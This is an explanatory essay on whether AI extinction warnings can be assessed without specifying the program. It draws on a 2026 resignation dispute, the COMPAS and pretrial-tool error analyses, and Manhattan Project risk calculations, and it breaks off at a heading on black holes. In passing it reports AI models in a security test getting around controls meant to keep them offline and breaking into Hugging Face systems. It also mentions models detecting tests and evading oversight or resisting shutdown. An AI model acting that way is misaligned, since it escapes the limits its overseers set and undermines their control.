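# Can AI Extinction Scenarios Be Evaluated Without Naming the Kind of Program That Would Cause the Harm?

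## What exactly is the objection, and who makes it?

An existential-risk scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) is a description of how AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The definition covers more than extinction because, as the philosopher Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, people who study such risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that humans would survive. These scenarios long had little place in policy debate. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas writes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, a 2024 essay critical of the trend, that this changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

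Most of the scenarios depend on superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The scenarios usually describe what such a system could do and often leave open how anyone would build it. Critics object that no such program exists and nobody will say what sort of program it would be, so nobody can study its dangers as a statistician studies the errors of a program that a bank or a court already uses.

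### The dispute of September 2026

The objection came back into the news after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years in research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, in a passage reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

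Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

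SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Coxon describing systems beyond human ability that could "hack anything", transform whole fields in a night and gain real power and wealth. This description covers only what the systems could do. Readers could only guess at their design from the kind of work Coxon used to do.

Coxon did point to things that exist. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that today's models know when researchers are testing them, and he saw the danger in recent security incidents at the leading AI companies. In the best known, in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon said the breach had helped spur him to speak, though he stressed that the problem was broader.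 But Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

### Programs and their kinds

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. Programs range from a high-school student's tic-tac-toe code to the code that runs a nuclear reactor's controls. Here, the kind of program a warning concerns means the program's design and, if its makers trained it, the method they used.

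In a rule system, people write the decisions down by hand. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, held several hundred if-then rules for identifying bacterial infections and recommending antibiotics. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could ask which rules had led to it.

A neural network has no such list. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine the output for a given input. A network for reading handwritten digits takes the brightness of each pixel and produces ten scores, one for each digit. Nobody writes rules for recognizing each digit. Instead, a training procedure shows the network thousands of labelled images and slightly adjusts the weights after its errors until the scores are right. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural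 network first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Arkoudas points out that the weights ordinarily stay fixed once training ends.

Hybrid systems combine learned networks with hand-written components such as search, rules or planning code. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to identify promising moves and evaluate positions, and a conventional search procedure to explore possible sequences of moves.

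An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a task. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer who responded to Coxon's colleagues within a day, describes the loop in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An ordinary program sends the LLM a description of the goal and the current situation and prompts it for a next step. The program carries out whatever the LLM suggests, updates its record of the situation, and starts again. For example, if a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, the LLM may first propose running the software's tests. The program runs them and sends back the error message, the LLM proposes a change to one line, and the loop continues until the tests pass. Newport adds that standard coding agents also contain long hand-written lists of commands that they will not execute,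 whatever the LLM proposes. Such agents are therefore hybrids too, and these kinds of program overlap more than their names suggest.

The term "AI" covers everything on this list, so it does not belong there. Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games at New York University, made this point in April 2023 with a mock-serious essay on whether the video game *Elden Ring* is an existential risk. In a post quoted in BGR's *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'*, he wrote that the field got its name from a 1956 workshop and keeps it because the name is good publicity. Newport observed in a follow-up essay of 10 September 2026, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that many of the most impressive AI systems, including programs that win at games, predict the structure of proteins or drive cars, have very little to do with LLMs.

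### Newport's answer, and Benthall's complaint about it

Newport thought he could say which program the Anthropic researchers had in mind. When Hubinger wrote "AI", in his view, Hubinger really meant LLM agents, and probably the small class of them involved in the summer's break-ins. Newport lists four features that set this class apart from the coding agents millions of developers use without alarm:

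- The agents have powerful tools and information for computer hacking.
- The LLM inside them has lost the guardrails that would make it refuse dangerous requests.
- Few or no checks limit which actions the outer program will carry out.
- The agents run for very long periods, sometimes days, with no human watching, and their code tells them never to give up.

He calls them "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents". He inferred this himself, since Hubinger mentions only AI and superintelligence in the message he quotes. Most of the label also doesn't describe a kind of program. Removing guardrails is a matter of training or design, but the hacking tools and the lack of a supervisor depend on how the LLM is used, and the same LLM could run without the tools and with a supervisor.

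Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for modelling large systems of interacting agents, took up the label the following day and found it still too loose. His post, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), starts from a textbook division of risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability, and he asks what each would be here. He readily identifies what is exposed as all human life from some date onward, though he wonders which outcomes Marks could consider "similarly bad" to extinction. He finds the hazard harder to identify. He argues that the term "AI" serves several political purposes and is too imprecise for a discussion of extinction. He considers Newport's phrase an improvement, but asks how long a horizon counts as long and how dangerous the equipment must be.

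On vulnerability, Benthall considers a popular story in which someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everybody. The virus would do the killing, and AI would only make it cheaper to produce or more likely. Whether such a virus is feasible is a question for biologists. A rogue swarm of agents that set off nuclear weapons would raise the same puzzle, because the weapons would be the direct hazard. Benthall then supposes that a lethal virus can be engineered and that somebody does it with the help of agents, though somebody might have done it later without them. Anyone worried about the virus should then want public-health institutions and liability rules that cover every maker of viruses, human or otherwise. He finds it odd that the warnings cause alarm about AI rather than about underinvestment in those defences.

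Arkoudas had made a similar argument about regulation. Nuclear regulators oversee the software in reactors, and aviation regulators oversee the software in aircraft, each to prevent a particular harm. He thinks rules for AI should likewise start from a problem and consider the technology second.

Benthall acknowledges that this treatment does not cover the fear that AI will achieve something humans could never have achieved alone. He had heard Hinton warn on the BBC that morning of a system that would come to dominate humanity through its own survival instinct, without any human using it as a weapon. Benthall again asks where the vulnerability lies, and would put the question to social scientists and researchers who study complex systems. They could examine the history of some humans trying to dominate others, the supply chains of energy and components the agents would depend on, and who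 would pay to run an agent that sought domination. Throughout, he draws comparisons with viruses, weapons and wars, whose dangers other sciences can investigate. He also says he favours regulating AI, so he is not arguing that the companies should be left alone.

### Newport and Togelius on what nobody has explained

Newport's longer-running argument concerns superintelligent machines rather than the agents of the summer. In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport is astonished that Yudkowsky went straight to why such machines would be bad news and never explained how anyone would build one. He likens this to lecturing on fences for cloned dinosaurs. When pressed, he writes, believers nearly always reply that people need only build an AI slightly smarter than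 themselves, which will build a smarter one, and so on. This idea, called recursive self-improvement, also lay behind Coxon's resignation. Newport considers it a sleight of hand that lets believers avoid explaining how to make the first machine in the series.

He still held this view in September 2026. "We have no idea how to create such machines", he wrote of superintelligent systems, adding that they may be impossible and that enlarging LLMs would fall well short of producing them. His two essays from that month are consistent only if one distinguishes these systems, which do not exist, from LLM agents, which do and which he expects to cause what he calls cyber mayhem. He can say what kind of program an LLM agent is, but on his account nobody can say what kind of program a superintelligence would be.

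A reader of the 2025 essay, who signed as Steven, gave a reason for not naming the kind of program. Steven works on the safety of superintelligence but doubts that LLMs will lead to it. As he reads the interview, Yudkowsky knows that AI has had more than one approach and expects researchers to look for another if LLMs fall short. Naming LLMs would then tie the warning to only one of several routes, so Steven sees the vagueness as part of the claim, while Newport sees it as an omission.

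Togelius objects that the threat from superintelligence has no known mechanism. In November 2023, in remarks that Arkoudas quotes, he compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons, pandemics, global warming and asteroid strikes. He said people have some evidence that each of those threats could occur and "an idea of the mechanism", but neither for superintelligence. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), from the same month, he summarised his opponents as arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems may hurt humanity in ways that people cannot foresee and, being outmatched, may not be able to stop. That argument, as he summarised it, necessarily leaves the route to harm unspecified.

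### Four claims

These critics make several complaints, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Some also question motives. Benthall notes that the AI companies are about to sell shares to the public, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as one imposed by the industry itself. Why people issue a warning is separate from whether it is sound, and setting motives aside leaves four claims.

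**The program does not exist.** The mildest version of this objection, that no such program exists yet, is common ground. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. The article adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Coxon himself wrote about what systems will "soon" be. Newport makes the stronger claim that nobody knows how to build such a program, and leaves open the even stronger claim that nobody ever could. Evidence about present models may settle the mildest claim without bearing on the other two.

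One claim in the objection is that the kind of program is not named. This claim is false once someone states the design and training method, but people can state these more or less precisely. "AI" specifies almost nothing, "LLM" much more, and "LLM agent" more still. Newport's four features narrow the field further, though Benthall would still like numbers. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Seth Baum, 2024) shows that a writer on extinction can commit to a kind, because its risk analysis, at least in its main question, is only about LLMs.

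**The harm pathway is missing.** A harm pathway is the chain of events from a program's behaviour to the harm. Critics are not the only ones who notice this gap. Chin (2025), who takes these dangers seriously and models six of them in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that discussion of AI risk often lacks concrete causal pathways from hazard to harm. The word "mechanism" can confuse the issue because it may refer to how the program comes to exist or to how it then does damage. For example, recursive self-improvement is a proposed explanation of how superintelligence could arise, but it doesn't explain how superintelligence would kill anyone.

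**The scenario cannot be tested.** A claim is testable if it makes some observations more or less likely than rival claims do. Togelius's demand for evidence suggests this objection, as does the dispute over the Hugging Face breach, which Coxon took as a sign of danger to come and Dinaburg as a security incident. If such a breach was equally likely under both views, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

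One of these claims can be true of a scenario while the other is false. Suppose someone predicts that a company will give an LLM agent control of its servers and that humanity will be extinct a year later. The prediction specifies a kind of program that already exists but leaves out how its control of the servers would lead to extinction. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined how AI might exploit nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change to kill every human. As one of them recounted in Scientific American, they concluded that success would be very hard though not completely out of the question. They set aside whether an AI would try. They described the weapons and germs in some detail but identified the program only as "AI".

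Whether a claim can be tested is also independent of whether it names an existing program, specifies the program's kind or describes a pathway to harm. Consider the claim that a laboratory's next model will resist shutdown in more than half of a fixed set of trials. The model does not yet exist, and the claim may leave its design entirely open and describes no route to catastrophe, but anyone with access to the finished model could quickly check it. Someone could also name an existing LLM agent, describe every step by which it might one day cause human extinction, and add that it will give no sign of the danger until the last step. That account would specify a program, its kind and a pathway, but it would give observers nothing to check before the last step.

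## What does a risk analysis of a loan-default or recidivism model measure?

Banks use programs to predict which borrowers will stop repaying, and courts use them to predict which defendants will commit new crimes. Analysts can compare these predictions with what later happened, which is why critics of the extinction warnings hold such programs up as the standard. The analysis rests on the same division of risk that Benthall applied to those warnings, and he writes it as a product:

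risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event could damage, and vulnerability is the share of that value the event would destroy. Suppose a house worth $300,000 stands where floods come one year in a hundred, and a flood would destroy a fifth of its value. The risk is 0.01 × $300,000 × 0.2, or $600 a year. An analyst can take the numbers from river records and insurance claims.

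### Expected loss on a loan

Lenders have their own names for these factors:

- The probability of default is the chance that a borrower fails to repay as agreed within a set period, usually a year. This is the hazard.
- The exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at that moment.
- The loss given default is the fraction of the debt that the lender never recovers, even after selling any collateral. This is the vulnerability.

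Suppose a borrower owes $20,000 and has a 4 percent chance of default, in which case the lender would lose 45 percent of the debt. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.45 × $20,000 = $360. This is an average over many such loans. Out of a hundred, the lender expects to lose nothing on 96 and $9,000 on each of the other four. All three inputs come from records of earlier loans, which show how many similar borrowers defaulted, what they owed and how much the lender got back.

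The lender can then check whether the 4 percent was right. Statisticians call a model well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans, each with a predicted default probability of 4 percent. If the model is well calibrated, about 400 of them should default in the year. If defaults are also independent, meaning one borrower's default doesn't make another's more likely, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. The count should then fall between roughly 360 and 440 in 95 years out of 100. A count of 520 would be six standard errors too high. Chance would almost never produce that, so the bank should conclude that its model is wrong. At $9,000 each, the 120 extra defaults would also have cost the bank about $1.1 million.

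Real defaults are correlated because borrowers share an economy. Suppose that 3.6 percent of borrowers default in an ordinary year and 5.2 percent in a recession, and that one year in four is a recession. The long-run average is 4 percent, as the model predicts, but a recession year has about 520 defaults. Over many years, the standard error of the yearly count is about 72 rather than 20, so the recession year's excess of 120 is less than two standard errors. The bank can no longer tell from one bad year whether the model is wrong or the economy was weak. Adding another 90,000 loans would barely help, since those borrowers would live through the same recession, so the bank has to wait for more years of data.

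If 4 percent of all borrowers default, a program that gives every borrower a 4 percent chance of default is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the bank choose between them. Analysts therefore also measure how well a program separates people who will default or reoffend from those who won't.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known analysis of this type concerns COMPAS, a commercial program from the company Northpointe that predicts recidivism, meaning a return to crime. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists at the news organisation tested those scores in 2016. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched the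 pretrial cases with court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of it. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
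| Share scored as higher risk, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored as low risk, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people scored as higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a fair test should look at predictive value, which was roughly equal, so a judge could read a high score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants whom the program wrongly classified as future criminals.

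Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides were describing the same arithmetic. She derived an identity that links the quantities in the table:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the predictive value. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the program gives a high score to 60 percent of those who will have a new arrest, and 60 percent of its high scores are correct. In the first group, 500 people will have a new arrest. The program gives high scores to 300 of them and to 200 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second group, 400 people will have a new arrest. The program gives high scores to 240 of them and to 160 of the other 600, a false positive rate of about 27 percent. The program finds future arrests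 equally well in both groups, and its high scores are equally reliable, but people who will not have a new arrest are more likely to get a high score in the first group because its base rate is higher.

If two groups have different base rates, any program that makes some errors cannot have equal predictive values, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at once. Chouldechova calculated that if the program used in Broward County lowered its false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping predictive values equal, it would miss about 70 percent of the black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28 percent. This trade-off depends only on counts of right and wrong predictions, so it applies equally to a neural network, a points table or a judge's intuition.

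Her result doesn't prove that COMPAS is fair. She describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, which statistics alone cannot settle. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as great for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as great.

Public data also let others correct the original work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which overstated the share of people with new arrests. Correcting it lowered the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also changed the predictive values, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute.

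### From errors to harm

The risk from a recidivism model depends on both its error rates and what people do with its scores. The hazard is a wrong high score, the exposure is everyone the court assesses, and the vulnerability is the harm a high score does to a person. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy in which high scorers receive the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups of defendants is then the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With Broward County's error rates and sentences twelve months apart, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not.

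Multnomah County in Oregon uses a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and attaches much milder consequences to its scores. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that judges there use the scores to decide how closely to monitor people they release, not whether to detain someone. The monitoring ranges from no reporting to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit. A wrong high score in Multnomah County might therefore mean a weekly phone call, while the same error could mean months in prison under Chouldechova's imaginary policy. Anyone who wants to estimate the harm has to know how people use the program as well as how often it errs.

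The Public Safety Assessment is simple enough to calculate by hand. For the risk of a new arrest, it adds 3 points for a pending charge, 2 for being 22 or younger, 2 for a previous sentence of incarceration and so on, up to a maximum of 13. It then sorts people into six groups. Lovins and Magnuson tested it on 7,077 people the county assessed between June 2023 and December 2025, using each person's earliest assessment and including only closed cases. In the lowest group, 7.5 percent of people returned to jail on a new arrest before their case closed. The share rose with each group, reaching 32.4 percent in the highest.

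Their main measure of how well the tool separates people is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest than to a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The tool's AUC was 0.658 overall, 0.627 for black defendants, 0.646 for white defendants and 0.677 for Hispanic defendants. Lovins and Magnuson consider this acceptable and note that most tools in criminal justice score between 0.60 and 0.70, but it still means that the tool puts the two people in the wrong order in about one pair in three.

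A separate flag for violence did far worse, with an AUC of 0.524. Of the people with the flag, 10.1 percent were arrested for a violent offence, against 5.8 percent of everyone else. But the tool flagged only 485 people, so roughly 380 out of 430 violent arrests involved people without a flag. The county had suspected that the flag was unreliable and had never shown it to judges. Lovins and Magnuson recommended continuing to withhold it from them.

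### What made these analyses possible

Each of these analyses concerned a fixed program. COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment recorded a score for each person, and nobody could revise it after learning what happened. The analysts also had a definite outcome, such as a new arrest within two years, and thousands of cases to check for it. ProPublica had to wait only two years for each defendant's result, and a pretrial case often takes only months. Human extinction has no earlier cases to count, and nobody would be alive afterward to record the result.

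The kind of program mattered much less. ProPublica's calculations used only COMPAS scores and arrest records, not the formula that produced the scores. Lovins and Magnuson could read every rule in the Public Safety Assessment, but their AUC would have been the same if a neural network had produced the same scores. For this type of analysis, the critics' strongest complaint is that the program in an extinction scenario does not exist and has no record, and naming its design would not supply one.

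Risk is also easier to analyze when a model has a narrow task. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), a draft chapter for an Oxford handbook, classes recidivism forecasts as "Narrow AI", which performs a single well-defined task. It contrasts them with "Super AI", its term for superintelligence, which it describes as poorly defined and perhaps unattainable. A forecast of new arrests can fail in only two ways, by predicting an arrest that doesn't happen or by missing one that does. An analyst cannot make such a short list of failures for a system that can do almost anything.

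### Where the measurements fall short

Even with these advantages, analysts often measure something other than what they care about. The courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested. Chouldechova cites federal figures for 2015, when American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some people whom she and ProPublica counted as law-abiding had probably reoffended without getting caught. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the error rates by race could be misleading. A larger sample would not correct this, because the same police practices would affect the new records too.

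When a bank rejects an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the people it lent to, so a model built from them may be wrong about everyone else, and the bank could not tell from those records. To check, it could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to bear the losses. Courts face the same problem with people they keep in jail, who cannot miss a hearing or commit a crime in the community. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, excluded these defendants when they tested the Public Safety Assessment in New Mexico.

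Their study also shows how poor the records of a program in daily use can be. They began with 53,268 cases and could use only 10,872. Many jails had incomplete release logs, and some supplied handwritten or badly scanned pages that software could not read. The tool reached an AUC of 0.678 for new arrests, slightly better than in Oregon. But race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6 percent of the sample, so Severson and colleagues could not say whether it worked equally well across racial groups, which is the central question in the COMPAS dispute. They could not answer it even though the program was known, the outcome was defined and thousands of people had scores.

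Populations also change. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment built it from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, and a court elsewhere cannot assume that the same patterns hold. When researchers retested it in New Mexico's Bernalillo County in 2024, its age-related items had almost no predictive power. Individuals change as well. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* found that models that ignore how long a person has gone without a new offence grow substantially less accurate over time unless they are recalibrated. Some tools deteriorate less. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* tested FoVOx, an existing tool for predicting violent crime, on a new group of people sentenced to forensic psychiatric care. It slightly overestimated the risk at 12 months and slightly underestimated it at 24.

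Someone has to approve each model before it has any results of its own. Developers can test it on old cases they held back while building it, including cases from a later period, but those tests reveal little about how it will perform if the future differs from the past. Mistakes in the old data also affect these tests. After the US Justice Department released PATTERN, a tool for predicting recidivism among federal prisoners, reviewers found discrepancies in some of the measures used to create it. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* describes the corrected version. New AI models also have no track record when companies test them before release.

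At this stage a program's design matters more. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks examine a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its predictions with real outcomes as they arrive. An analyst who has no outcomes yet can still check whether a lending model assumes that house prices never fall, but this requires knowing how the model works.

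### Who has to check

The law requires little of this checking. The Federal Reserve issued its guidance in April 2026 with two other US banking regulators, replacing guidance from 2011. It expects banks to validate a model before first using it in most cases and to monitor its performance afterwards. But the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or take unsafe risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, is binding but narrower. It lets a lender use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a credit-scoring system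 only if the system is statistically sound and the lender periodically revalidates it.

Whether a recidivism tool must be validated depends on who uses it. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish its federal prison tool every year, according to the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. California's SB 36 requires validation of pretrial tools. The law defines validation as using scientifically accepted methods to measure how accurately and reliably a tool assesses the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new offence, as Sonoma County (2023) explains in its validation report.

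Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own default estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold have to compare those estimates regularly with actual default rates. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale and monitor them in use. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. The testing and monitoring requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

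The American banking guidance does not cover generative AI, such as large language models, or agentic AI, which includes the LLM agents Newport worries about. The regulators say they left these systems out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out their own controls for them. In April 2026, the OCC said the regulators planned to request information on how banks use them.

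## Can a danger be assessed before the thing that would cause it exists?

Scientists have assessed the dangers of several things before they existed, and in most of those cases the outcome is now known. These cases are evidence against the view, held by some critics, that nobody can assess the dangers of an AI program that hasn't been built. Such a program does lack a record of errors, so nobody can analyse it the way ProPublica analysed COMPAS.

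### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, before any nuclear bomb existed, the physicist Edward Teller alarmed colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley, California. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Teller feared a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air and fuse more nitrogen, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, another physicist, estimated that this was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the air.

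A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report at the Los Alamos laboratory. Bombs that split heavy nuclei existed by then, but nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, which would also fuse light nuclei and be far more powerful. The three could still cover the hydrogen bomb because most of their calculation was about air.

The calculation compares the rate at which fusion supplies energy with the rate at which radiation removes it, because a fire can spread through air only if fusion is faster. Fusing nitrogen nuclei releases at most 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) per reaction. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes without heating the next layer of air.

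Since nobody knew the fusion rate, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV, and that all of this energy would stay where it was released. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

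The three physicists still thought that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT, and the air again did not ignite.

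The Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman distrusted this kind of reasoning. Before an underwater test in 1946, he wrote to Bethe that he feared a bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". The test did not ignite the sea, and in 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that doing so would take an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

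### A wrong prediction about a bomb that did exist

Bridgman's general worry was better founded than this particular fear. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

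The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers missed a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly expected only lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but lithium-7 produced it too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the story as an example of a model that was too narrow. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) tells it as a warning about superintelligence, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, also includes a version.

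The story is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say people believed it because physicists had barely studied the reaction before the test, and their estimate of its rate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and Livermore got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

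Bravo's designers knew exactly what kind of device they had built, but its yield was 2.5 times what they predicted. The 1946 report covered bombs that nobody could yet design, and its conclusion held. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that left room for error because they wanted an upper limit that could not be exceeded, whereas Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, which can turn out too high or too low. An error as large as Bravo's would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but the factor was that low only at temperatures thousands of times higher than any bomb produces in air.

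### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this concern about hidden errors into a rule. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, they are giving its probability on the assumption that their own argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

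P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case the experts analysed, and the second covers the case in which they made a serious mistake. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, and the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. If someone else checked the argument and this halved the chance of a flaw, the total would fall by almost half.

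Experts' papers may be flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

The rule raises very low estimates because almost any other number is higher. By the same logic, it lowers estimates close to certainty, so it also applies to someone who claims to have proved that AI will kill everyone.

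The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest number to estimate. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make the thing dangerous. To the objection that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, they reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The second term therefore matters in practice only when someone can say how the harm might come about.

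### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

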